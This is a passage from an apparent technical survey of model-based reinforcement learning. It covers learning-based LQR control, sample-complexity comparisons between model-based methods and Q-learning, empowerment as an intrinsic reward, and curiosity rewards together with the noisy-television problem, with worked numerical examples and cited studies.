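A controller that learns while operating also has the problem that its own actions limit what its data can show. Suppose the effect of the action is also unknown, so that next x = a·x + b·u + noise, where a and b both equal 1. A controller that estimates a = 0.77 and b = 0.5 will choose a gain of 0.46. Under its model, each deviation should shrink by a factor of 0.77 − 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.54. The true factor is 1 − 0.46, which is also 0.54. The data therefore fit the wrong model as well as the true one, so the controller keeps the same gain and its loss stays 5.6% above the minimum.

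Adding random noise to the actions resolves this problem but makes control somewhat worse. Mania and colleagues show that if the variance of the noise falls as one over the square root of time, the total excess cost over T steps grows roughly as √T. The corresponding guarantee for the robust controller grows as T^(2/3). Over a million steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

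Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, work out when a controller doesn't need this continual experimentation. Their condition is that any model error that can't be detected from the data must be harmless. In the room, this holds if heating and cooling are free. The best gain is then a/b, and small errors that leave the data unchanged multiply a and b by the same factor, so the gain doesn't change. Under this condition, the expected total excess cost of certainty equivalence with a short initial period of exploration grows only as the square of log T. They also prove that growth of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case for a family of systems that includes one where the condition fails.

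Their algorithm starts with a controller that stabilises the system, and falls back on it if the estimates go wrong. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that existing certainty-equivalence methods need either such a controller or extremely small initial errors. In a system where a = 3, an agent that starts with neither could lose control before learning enough to regain it.

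### The cost of doing without a model

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares the two kinds of method on two tasks. One is to find the value of a fixed policy from a single long run. The model-based method estimates the matrix that takes each state to the next, then computes the value from it. The model-free method, least-squares temporal differences, assumes that value is a quadratic function of the state. It fits the coefficients so that the value of each state matches the cost there minus the average cost, plus the value of the next state.

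In the limit of long runs, the model-free method always had the larger error. For a family of systems with n state variables, its squared error was at least of order n³ divided by the length of the run, while the model-based method's was of order n² divided by the same length. With ten state variables, the model-free method would therefore need roughly ten times the data to reach the same error. This is probably because each transition gives the model n measurements, one for each state variable, while temporal differences reduce the transition to a single equation about cost. The number of unknowns doesn't explain the gap, since the model's matrix has n² entries and the value function has only about half as many coefficients.

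The other task was to find a good policy. The model-based method applied random actions in N short runs of T steps, fitted A and B, and used them to compute a gain. The model-free method was a policy gradient, which adds noise to its actions and shifts the gain towards the variations that were followed by lower cost. The total cost depends on more than the latest action, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the cost expected regardless of that action. The table shows how the excess cost scales for n state variables and d control inputs, with an example for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 20.

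| Method | Excess cost, up to constants | Data needed relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | T²dn³/N | 40,000 |
| Policy gradient, expected future cost as baseline | Tdn²/N | 200 |
| Policy gradient, exact effect of each action | d²n/N | 5 |

Tu and Recht gave the policy gradient one advantage in this comparison by supplying the exact baselines, which a real learner would have to estimate. The method in the last row uses the expected effect of each action on later costs, which is hard to determine without knowing the dynamics. Tu and Recht also proved that, on these systems, no method that tries out linear controllers can improve on the model's rate by more than a constant factor.

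In other respects, the problems were chosen to make the mathematics possible. Actions carried no penalty, and the controller could completely cancel the predictable part of the next state, which ensured that the policy gradient would converge to the best policy. The systems were stable even without control, and each run had a fixed length, so a bad estimate could never cause the kind of runaway seen with a = 3. The results also describe only the limit as N grows, and don't show how much data is needed before the rates apply. They are strong evidence that a correct model saves data in the long run, but they don't show that planning with one is safe when there is still little data.

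The gap can be far larger in other problems. According to Tu and Recht, Sun and colleagues constructed problems where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the horizon for any method that meets their definition of model-free, but only polynomially for a model-based method.

### Small tables with a simulator

For problems with a finite table of states and actions, the most precise comparisons assume a simulator that can start from any state, take any action and return a random next state. The learner can sample from the simulator but doesn't know its transition probabilities. Because the learner doesn't have to explore, the remaining question is how many samples it needs of each action in each state.

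Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, where H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and ε is the permitted error in value. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that a model fitted by counting estimates the value of every action to within ε from about H³/ε² samples of each action in each state, up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved a lower bound of the same order for any method.

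Keeping the total error to ε takes about H³/ε² samples, whereas a simple argument along the lines of the simulation lemma would give H⁴/ε². With n samples, the estimated average value of the next state is wrong by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of that value. The simple argument allows σ to be of order H at each of about H steps, so the total error could reach H²/√n. But the variances at successive steps, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². That averages to H per step, so σ is typically about √H and the total error is about H√H/√n. Setting this equal to ε gives n = H³/ε².

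Acting on slightly wrong values can multiply the loss by H, so accurate values don't guarantee an equally good policy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) proves that planning in the fitted model avoids this problem. The resulting policy is within ε of the best one with the same order of samples, as long as ε is at most √H.

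Their result holds even when there is too little data to estimate the transition probabilities well. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an action leads to any of a million states with equal probability. A model built from 1,000 samples gives zero probability to at least 999,000 of those states, so its total variation distance from the truth is at least 0.999, and the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. But planning uses only the average value of the next state. Values lie between 0 and 10, so their standard deviation is at most 5, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 samples is at most 0.16.

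That calculation assumes the values are known independently of the samples, but they come from the same data, which could introduce a selection effect like the one in the two-action problem. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by comparing the model with an altered copy in which the agent can never leave the state in question. Values in the copy don't depend on the samples from that state, so the usual statistics of averages apply to them.

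Later work removed the remaining restrictions on ε. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) covered the full range of accuracies by slightly perturbing the rewards or by choosing actions more conservatively. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) showed that ordinary planning in the fitted model, without either change, is optimal up to a constant factor when the number of samples of each action is fixed in advance. Zurek and Chen also found gaps in the proof of a lower bound that Azar and colleagues published in 2013, and supplied a new one for this kind of sampling.

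Zurek and Chen have a similar result for average reward without discounting, with the diameter of the problem in place of the horizon. The diameter is the longest expected time to get from one state to another when the agent travels as quickly as possible. In the two-action problem, no action leads back once the reward has ended, so the diameter is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Q-learning's extra factor

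Ordinary Q-learning needs about H⁴/ε² samples of each action in each state. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and constructed a problem with four states and two actions where Q-learning needs at least this many. They attribute the inefficiency to overestimation: each update uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and the error passes into the estimates for earlier states. With only one action there is no maximum to take, and the required number falls to H³/ε².

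Planning with a fitted model also takes the maximum of noisy estimates, but only after averaging all the samples of each action. Q-learning as analysed here uses each sample for one update and then discards it. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (Wainwright, 2019) showed that a modest change to Q-learning closes the gap in sample requirements. The learner periodically freezes its current estimates and uses a large batch of samples to compute an accurate average target for them. It then uses each new sample only to estimate how the target has changed since the freeze. Because it evaluates both the frozen and current estimates on the same sample, most of the noise cancels. This lowers the sample requirement for accurate values to the order of H³/ε², without a table of transition probabilities.

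The model's advantage therefore comes partly from reusing data. In the two-action problem, a Q-learner that replayed its 25 records reached the same value as the model, and a Q-learner can match the model on any finite table if it replays the records for long enough. The difference in memory is more lasting. With 1,000 states and ten actions, a full transition table has ten million entries and a table of Q values has 10,000. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based methods are now known to be statistically optimal with a simulator, with data the agent collects itself, and with a fixed set of records. It is still unknown whether model-free methods can match them in every regime while using less memory.

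### What the difference means at γ = 0.99

At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. For an error of 1, which is 1% of the largest possible value, the formulas give a million samples of each action in each state for the model and a hundred million for Q-learning. If a simulator takes a millisecond per sample, a problem with ten states and two actions would take about five and a half hours with the model and 23 days with Q-learning. At γ = 0.9 the two sample counts differ by only a factor of ten.

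These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which are large. The explicit bound in Zurek and Chen requires about 12 billion samples of each action in each state of this problem for 95% confidence. The lower bound for Q-learning contains the square of a logarithm, which at a hundred million updates is about 340, more than the hundredfold gap. The theorems therefore don't prove that Q-learning needs a hundred times as much data at γ = 0.99. They do establish that when the horizon doubles, the number of samples required rises about eightfold with a model and about sixteenfold with Q-learning. Experiments by Wainwright, which Li and colleagues cite, had already suggested that the requirement for Q-learning grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

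### When the model class is wrong

All these results assume that some setting of the model's parameters matches the real system. Tu and Recht quote a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more data but do better in the end, because they don't suffer from bias in the model. Their theorems support the claim about data but can't test the claim about bias, because the systems they study are linear, as the model assumes.

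In the room example, the model is biased if an engineer sets b to 0.5 when it is really 1 and fits only a. With data from random actions, the estimate of a converges to the correct value of 1. The resulting controller has a gain of 0.78 and a predicted cost of 2.56, but its actual cost is 1.69, which is 4.5% above the optimum. If the engineer instead keeps refitting to data from the controller's own operation, the estimate of a settles at 0.77 and the gain at 0.46. The predicted and actual costs are then both 1.71, which is 5.6% above the optimum. Refitting therefore makes the cost prediction accurate but the controller slightly worse, and neither controller improves with more data. A policy gradient that adjusts the gain using actual costs makes no assumption about b and would eventually reach the optimal gain of 0.618.

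The bound in Mania and colleagues still applies because it doesn't depend on why the parameters are wrong, so a small permanent error in them causes a small permanent loss. But the bound requires the true system to be linear. If the heater has a maximum output, or the room loses heat faster when it is warm, no values of a and b are correct and the bound doesn't apply.

A table can represent any transition probabilities between its states, but those states can omit information that affects the probabilities. If a car's risk of breaking down depends on how long ago a garage last checked it, a table with only "running" and "broken" mixes cars with very different risks. The estimated breakdown rate then depends on how often the owner had the car checked while recording the data. Q-learning has the same weakness, because its targets use the value of the next recorded state and so assign the same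 value to all running cars. To avoid the error, a method has to evaluate policies by the total reward they actually produce. The policy gradient without a useful baseline did this in the linear problem, and it needed on the order of 40,000 times as much data as the model.

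## A pendulum rewarded for its own influence: intrinsic reward from a learned model

In all the problems so far, the reward came from the task. When an agent computes its reward from a learned model, errors in the model can also give it the wrong goal.

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) studied an agent that controls a simulated pendulum. Its only reward was empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. Earlier work had mostly computed it for small grid worlds with known transition probabilities, but the pendulum agent had to learn them.

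### Influence as channel capacity

Empowerment is based on a measure from information theory of how much a receiver can learn about a message sent through a noisy channel. Here the message is the agent's action, and the receiver sees only the state that follows. Empowerment is high when different actions lead to clearly different states, because the receiver can then work out which action the agent took, and it is zero when every action leads to the same state.

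The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

C(s) = max over p of Σ p(a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) log [ P(s′ | s, a) / M(s′) ]

The distribution p gives the probability of choosing each action. The first sum runs over actions a and the second over next states s′. M(s′) is the overall probability of reaching s′ when the agent chooses actions according to p, so the logarithm compares how likely s′ is after one particular action with how likely it is in general. The result is in bits for base-2 logarithms and in nats for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats. With N actions, the highest possible value is log N, which is reached only if no two actions can lead to the same next state.

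Jung and colleagues show why the maximum over p matters with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, the outcome is nearly always the same and carries only about 0.06 nats of information about the action. Taking the last action half the time raises this to 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the agent can in effect choose between two outcomes.

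The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to find the maximum. It starts by giving every action equal probability. It then computes the inner sum for each action, which measures how distinctive that action's outcomes are, and raises the probabilities of the actions with the most distinctive outcomes. It repeats these two steps until the result stops changing.

An "action" in the formula can also be a sequence of actions, with s′ as the state at the end. Empowerment then tends to be high where the agent can reach many other places. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) reports high values at the gaps in the internal walls of a small grid world, and the highest value at the centre of an open grid. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a taxi in a grid world and found that it rose near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi another way to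 change the state.

### Balancing a pendulum without being told to

The simulated pendulum is a one-metre rod attached to a motor. The motor's strongest torque is about half what is needed to hold the rod horizontal, so the agent can get the rod upright only by swinging it back and forth. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chooses one of five torques. There are 125 possible sequences of three torques, so three-step empowerment can't exceed ln 125, or 4.83 nats.

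An agent that seeks empowerment should end up balancing the rod upright, because that position is unstable and small pushes have large effects there. A push that changes the rod's speed by 0.1 radians per second moves it by about 0.10 radians over the next 0.6 seconds if it starts upright, but by only 0.03 if it starts hanging down. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) show more generally in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* that when actions are weak, empowerment depends on how sensitive later states are to those actions.

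Jung and colleagues first gave the agent the true dynamics. At each step, it chose the torque that led to the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the rod up and balanced it almost as directly as a controller optimised to do so. The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from many starting positions. It also brought a two-link acrobat into a handstand, although one of the three available actions was a ready-made balancing controller.

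Even with the true dynamics, the reward depended on an assumption about noise. The simulations were deterministic, so different torque sequences would almost always lead to different states, and empowerment would be at its maximum nearly everywhere. Jung and colleagues added artificial noise to the outcomes to prevent this. All states score about the same if there is too little noise, while too much hides the effects of the actions. They had no systematic way to choose the amount, so they set it by trial and error for each problem.

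### Learning the dynamics

In the second experiment, the agent started without knowing how the pendulum moved. It learned this by Gaussian process regression, which predicts a function's value at a new point from its values at points already observed, with more weight on nearby ones. Each prediction also has a variance, which grows with distance from the data. The agent used ten Gaussian processes, one for each combination of the five torques and the two state variables, angle and angular velocity. Each predicted the change in its variable over one step, and the agent retrained them after every ten steps.

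To forecast three steps ahead, the agent predicted one step at a time, treating the mean of each prediction as the true state when predicting the next. It used the variance of the last step as the variance of the whole forecast. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out uncertainty from the earlier steps, but they considered the error negligible over such a short horizon.

Understating the noise variance makes the agent's influence look greater than it is. Suppose each step adds noise with variance 1 to an object's position, and the available action sequences spread its final position with variance 9. After three steps the noise has variance 3. With normally distributed signal and noise, the channel capacity is ½ ln(1 + signal variance/noise variance), which gives 0.69 nats. A forecast that passes only the mean from one step to the next counts only the last step's noise, with variance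 1, and gives 1.15 nats. The overstatement is larger where the dynamics amplify small disturbances, so it would push the agent towards unstable positions. For the pendulum, that is the upright position, where an observer would want it to go anyway.

Lack of data has the opposite effect. The variance of a Gaussian process reflects both noise and the agent's ignorance, but the capacity formula treats all of it as noise, so an unfamiliar state looks like one where actions make little difference. An agent that followed these scores would tend to stay where its model was already good.

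Jung and colleagues corrected for this by raising the scores of uncertain actions:

adjusted score = C + w × (log N − C)

where C is the estimated empowerment of the state that the action leads to, and w runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. With N = 125, an estimate of 2 nats and w = 0.5, the adjusted score is 3.41. The agent therefore treats an action it knows nothing about as if it led to the greatest possible influence. However, w depends only on uncertainty about the next step. If the agent can predict its next state well but not what it could do from there, the correction leaves a doubtful estimate almost unchanged.

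### The comparison with R-max

Jung and colleagues compared this agent with R-max, which treats unfamiliar actions as leading to the highest possible reward. R-max received a penalty of 1 for each step when the pendulum was not nearly upright and still. It divided the state space into a grid to estimate penalties and transitions. Each episode lasted 500 steps and began with the rod hanging down.

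| Agent | Episodes until behaviour settled | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment with Gaussian processes | 3 | 1,500 |
| R-max, grid size 25 | 23 | 11,500 |
| R-max, grid size 50 | 60 | 30,000 |
| R-max, grid size 75 | 117 | 58,500 |
| R-max, grid size 100 | 165 | 82,500 |

The empowerment agent first reached the upright position after about 250 steps. R-max took more than ten times as long even with the coarsest grid. Once both had settled, R-max did somewhat better on the task's own cost, which the empowerment agent had never received.

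It is hard to tell how much of the speed-up comes from empowerment, because the agents differed in both their objectives and their kinds of model. A Gaussian process applies what it learns in one state to similar states, but the grid treats each cell separately, so R-max had to visit nearly every cell and try every torque there. R-max also took longer to learn with finer grids, which suggests that the grid was a major cause of the delay.

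R-max also had to learn the cost. Jung and colleagues explain that a Gaussian process would have done this badly because the cost is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the goal. After enough identical observations, the process would confidently predict the same cost everywhere, and the agent could miss the goal for a long time. R-max could still use Gaussian processes for the transitions, as Jung and colleagues note. An R-max agent with such a model and a known cost would have been a better test of the objective, as would an agent with the uncertainty bonus but no empowerment.

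The task also suited empowerment because the target, the upright position, was the most empowered one. Jung and colleagues point out that if the task were to hold the rod at an angle, the agent would still bring it upright. They tested the learned model only on the pendulum; the bicycle and acrobat experiments used the true dynamics. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) presented a faster way to compute empowerment for continuous actions, but demonstrated it on a pendulum with known dynamics and left learned models to future work.

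### How model error changes the reward

A smaller example shows how errors in estimated probabilities affect empowerment. A robot on ice can try to move left or right, but with probability e it slips and goes the other way. If e is the same for both actions, empowerment in bits is

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The robot has one bit of influence if it never slips and none if it slips half the time. Suppose the true slip rate is 20%.

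| Estimated slip rate | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 20% (true rate) | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0 |

An estimate of 10%, which is ten points too low, adds 0.25 bits and nearly doubles the reward for being on the ice, while an estimate ten points too high removes only 0.16 bits. If the robot estimates the slip rate from ten moves, the estimate is right on average, but the resulting empowerment averages 0.36 bits instead of 0.28. Empowerment is a convex function of the transition probabilities, so errors in them raise it more than they lower it. The predicted value of the risky plan in the two-action problem was too high on average for the same reason.

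The bias remains even when the agent has no influence. Suppose both actions lead to either of two states with equal probability. The true empowerment is zero, but an estimate can't be negative, so any chance difference between the two actions' recorded outcomes counts as influence. The usual approximation for this bias is (N − 1)(K − 1)/(2n), where N is the number of actions, K the number of outcomes and n the number of samples. Here it gives about 0.025 nats for 20 samples, ten of each action, and 0.0025 nats for 200. A reward computed this way is therefore most inflated in the states the agent has visited least.

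An average of 0.025 nats can still mislead an agent that seeks the highest score, because the agent responds to the extremes. If one action happens to lead to the first state eight times in ten and the other only twice, the state where the agent took those actions appears to offer 0.28 bits, as much as the ice really does. A difference that large is rare in any one state, but among a hundred states where the agent has no influence, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will look as controllable as the ice.

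Whether a learned model overestimates or underestimates empowerment depends on how it treats untried actions. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, computed one-step empowerment from counts in a grid world with ice and deadly lava. Their model initially gives an untried action an equal probability of leading to any state. All untried actions therefore have the same predicted outcomes, so an unfamiliar state has an estimated empowerment of zero. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed in its starting state.

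The starting assumption can't be the whole explanation. With one step of lookahead, most dry floor offers the same empowerment even under a perfect model, so the agent had little to gain by leaving. It also lacked the uncertainty bonus that Jung and colleagues used. When Mantiuk and colleagues added a reward for improving the model, the agent explored most of the environment and learned to avoid the ice.

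They repeated the experiment with Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed model of the world from images. Finding the best action probabilities took too much computation, so they assumed all actions were equally likely. The reward was therefore not true empowerment, and could fail to reflect a rare but important action like the odd one among the hundred. This agent explored its starting room but never got through the narrow exit.

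### Estimating influence without transition probabilities

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided using a transition model. They considered accurate models too hard to learn. They also considered the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm too slow because it enumerates every state and action sequence.

Their method works backwards from outcomes to actions. The information that an outcome carries about an action equals the uncertainty about the action beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. A neural network called a decoder estimates the probability q(a | s, s′) that the agent took action a, given the states before and after. The estimated information is then

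H(a) + average of log q(a | s, s′)

where H(a) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, and the average is over what the agent actually did and what followed. The transition probabilities affect which outcomes occur, but the agent never has to know them.

An imperfect decoder can only lower this quantity, provided that the average is over the true distribution of outcomes. This makes the estimate a variational lower bound. On the ice, a decoder built on the mistaken belief that the robot slips 10% of the time gives 0.21 bits, below the true 0.28, whereas the same mistake in a transition model gave 0.53, above it.

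However, the guarantee applies only if the decoder is evaluated on data that weren't used to train it. If the robot slips once in ten moves and uses that record both to fit the decoder and to compute the average, the result is 0.53 again. Mannor and colleagues solved this problem for predicted values by testing a plan on new data.

Mohamed and Rezende checked their method in grid worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also compute empowerment exactly. Their agent saw only images. In a two-room world, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90, which suggests that the ranking of states was almost perfect but the scale was somewhat off. An agent looking for the most empowered state needs only the ranking. Mohamed and Rezende also tried versions that used a transition model and found them less efficient.

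### A model designed for the calculation

Later work on harder problems was less favourable to variational bounds. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes them as often biased, unstable in training and in need of a lot of data. Zhao, Lu and colleagues returned to a learned model, but chose its form so that empowerment would be easy to compute.

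Their method, Latent-GCE, uses neural networks to compress observations and action sequences into short lists of numbers, called latent representations. It then learns a matrix G(s) for each starting state, such that

latent final state = G(s) × latent action sequence + noise

The final state depends linearly on the actions, though it can depend on the starting state in any way. When the noise is normally distributed, the capacity of such a channel has an exact solution that depends on the singular values of G(s), which measure how strongly the actions move the final state in different directions.

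Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and a later variational method. All three kept a ball near the centre of a box, where it is free to move in every direction, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. When the agent saw only images of the pendulum, Mohamed and Rezende's method did not give the upright position a high score, whereas Latent-GCE produced scores close to the analytical solution and trained a policy that swung the pendulum up. Latent-GCE also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, but in that test it was compared only with random actions.

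The easy calculation depends on assumptions about noise. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the method, sets the noise in the latent space to a standard size instead of estimating it. The score therefore depends on how far actions move the average outcome, and not directly on how much outcomes vary around it. If gusts of wind make a drone's position less predictable without changing its average response to the controls, its true empowerment is lower in windy places, but the training objective would not require the estimate to be lower too.

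Prediction error alone is also a weak test of whether such a model is good enough. Over a short interval, a pendulum's motion depends mostly on its current speed and on gravity, so a model that ignores the motor could predict the next state quite well. But it would give every state an empowerment of zero. The reward depends on the differences between predictions for different actions, which can be much smaller than the predicted motion.

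### Larger environments

Recent work has moved from short action sequences to skills, which are policies that respond to what happens as they run. Empowerment then measures how much later states reveal about which skill the agent is using. In *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) kept a learned model but required it to predict only latent representations instead of simulating the whole environment. Their agents learned about as many skills as the leading method, which had access to a model of the transition dynamics, including in settings with high-dimensional observations and highly random outcomes. The method also outperformed other model-based approaches.

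*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not use a transition model. Its agent learns a set of skills, along with a classifier that identifies the skill in use from the states it produces. A state gets a high empowerment score if the classifier can tell apart many skills that start from it. A separate policy learns to reach such states, and the agent then uses its skills from there.

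They compared this method with Mohamed and Rezende's and with Latent-GCE, using a four-legged robot in a walled arena. The new agent walked to the centre, where it had room to move in every direction, while the other two barely moved. When the score depended only on the position of a ball, the new agent walked to the ball and kicked it in different directions. The Latent-GCE agent sometimes reached the ball too, but kicked it into a corner, where the robot should have less control over it.

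Ji and colleagues attribute Latent-GCE's difficulty to the data it needs. Its model requires examples of many different action sequences in the regions where empowerment is high, and this requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of dimensions grows. Like an agent that avoids a good but unfamiliar action, the agent won't seek out a region until the model predicts that it is valuable, and the model can't predict that without data from there.

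Variational estimates had problems even in the new method. When the score covered all 42 variables describing the robot and the ball, one version of the classifier overfitted to tiny movements, so the estimated empowerment was high although the robot did nothing useful. Ji and colleagues therefore also judged their agents by outside measures, such as distance from the ball, and in several experiments they chose which variables the score would cover. In Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, they limited the score to the agent's inventory. Otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control its own hunger or health precisely, including how to lower them.

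With that restriction, the Crafter agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in each run after a billion steps of training. It gathered materials, made tools and built shelters without any reward from the game. The best earlier result for exploration by intrinsic reward was about 5.5 achievements with the same amount of training.

Results are less encouraging when the agent sees images. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Dreamer with 24 intrinsic rewards and tested how well the resulting models supported new tasks. In simulated robot tasks where the agent received joint positions and similar measurements, many rewards based on empowerment or skills did better than random exploration. In Crafter, where the agent saw images, many of these rewards gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues suspect that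 variational estimates of information work poorly with high-dimensional observations.

The two Crafter studies differ too much to compare directly. Ji and colleagues' agent received 1,345 numbers describing the game, and trained for 200 times as many steps as the agents that learned from images. Its designers had also specified which part of the world it should influence. The representation mattered in the image experiments as well, since rewards based on empowerment and skills did better with models that weren't trained to reconstruct the images.

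## Rewarding surprise and disagreement: the noisy television problem

An agent that seeks empowerment uses its model to estimate how much influence it has, so errors in the model distort the reward. Other intrinsic rewards increase with the model's errors. They send the agent where its model predicts badly, because it should have the most to learn there. But randomness also causes bad predictions, and the agent can't learn anything from it.

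### Prediction error as a reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the simplest version in 1991. As Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it, the reward for a step is the distance between the next state that the model predicted and the one that occurred:

r = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

The agent also trains its model on each step, so the reward for a familiar transition should fall over time, and the agent should move on to something new.

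Rewarding agents for prediction error can work surprisingly well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), prediction error was the only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. A network compressed each image into a list of features, and the reward was the squared error in predicting those features. The agents never saw the game score, but they scored more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features. They also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

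### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues then built an environment to expose the method's main weakness. The agent received a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room of a nine-room maze. With that reward alone, it never found the goal. When they added prediction error to the reward, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after a long time.

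That experiment measured how often the agent reached the goal, not how long it spent at the television. Bhaskara and Wang measured time directly in a 30 × 30 grid where each cell shows a picture made of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture. In the other half, a cell shows a new random picture on every visit. An agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand of its 35,000 steps. Its model's average error in that half was 7.11 at the end. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give 7.07, so the model had learned nothing useful about that half.

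### Model error and noise

Suppose an outcome has mean μ and variance σ², and the model predicts m. The expected squared error is then

(m − μ)² + σ²

A reward for prediction error includes both the first term, which is the model's error about the mean and shrinks with more data, and the second, which is noise and does not shrink.

Suppose an agent stands between a fair coin and an unexplored corridor with ten lamps, each of which is always on or always off. Heads and "on" count as 1, tails and "off" as 0. The agent's model already predicts 0.5 for the coin, the best possible prediction. It also starts by predicting 0.5 for each lamp, and every visit moves that prediction halfway to the correct value.

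| Visit or flip | Reward from one lamp | Reward from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Total if repeated forever | 0.33 | Unlimited |

The total reward from all ten lamps can never exceed 3.33, and the total reward from flipping the coin exceeds that after 14 flips. The agent therefore gets more reward by flipping the coin forever, although it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

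Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model or missing information can have the same effect as true randomness. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm shaking a bunch of keys. The robot may never predict where each key will land, even though the keys obey ordinary physics.

One partial remedy is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. A network learns to guess the agent's action from the images before and after it, and the agent predicts only the features that this network uses. A television that flickers by itself should then have no effect on the reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the remedy fails if the agent has a remote control, because the random images then depend on its actions. The agent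 in the maze had a remote control, and the television slowed it down even when it predicted only these features.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. In the version that Bhaskara and Wang test, the reward is the model's error on a transition before training on it, minus its error afterwards. The reward for visiting a lamp is 0.19 the first time and quickly falls towards zero.

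The coin can still produce a reward. If the model also moves its prediction for the coin halfway to each result, a flip of heads changes the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.063, an apparent improvement of 0.19, although the prediction for the next flip is now worse. In the long run, the reward averages 0.25 per flip. Smaller updates reduce this reward but don't eliminate it. As with predicted values and empowerment, the problem comes from testing a model on the data it was trained on.

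*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) avoids this with a second network that learns the average error the previous version of the model would make for each observation and action. The reward is this expected error minus the current model's error on a new observation, both on a logarithmic scale. For the coin, the two are equal on average once the model has settled, so the reward averages zero.

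Bhaskara and Wang reward the agent with the model's current error minus a second network's estimate of the error that will remain when the model has finished learning. They derive this reward from the model's total improvement on everything the agent has seen. Suppose the agent is rewarded after each update for the reduction in error on all past transitions. Summing these rewards cancels the intermediate errors and leaves, for each transition, the error when the agent encountered it minus the error at the end of training.

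### Information gain

A more principled reward is the amount that an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Let w stand for the unknown parameters of the model. The expected information gain from taking action a in state s is

H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | s, a, w)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the part that would remain even if it knew w. The difference is therefore its epistemic uncertainty.

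Checking a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off gives one bit of information on the first visit and none afterwards. Flipping a coin known to be fair gives no information about its bias. If every possible bias is equally likely at first, the first flip gives about 0.28 bits and the hundredth about 0.007.

Calculating this requires a probability distribution over models, which is difficult for neural networks. Houthooft and colleagues' 2016 algorithm, VIME, approximates the distribution with a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. According to Hou and colleagues, such methods require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

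### Disagreement among models

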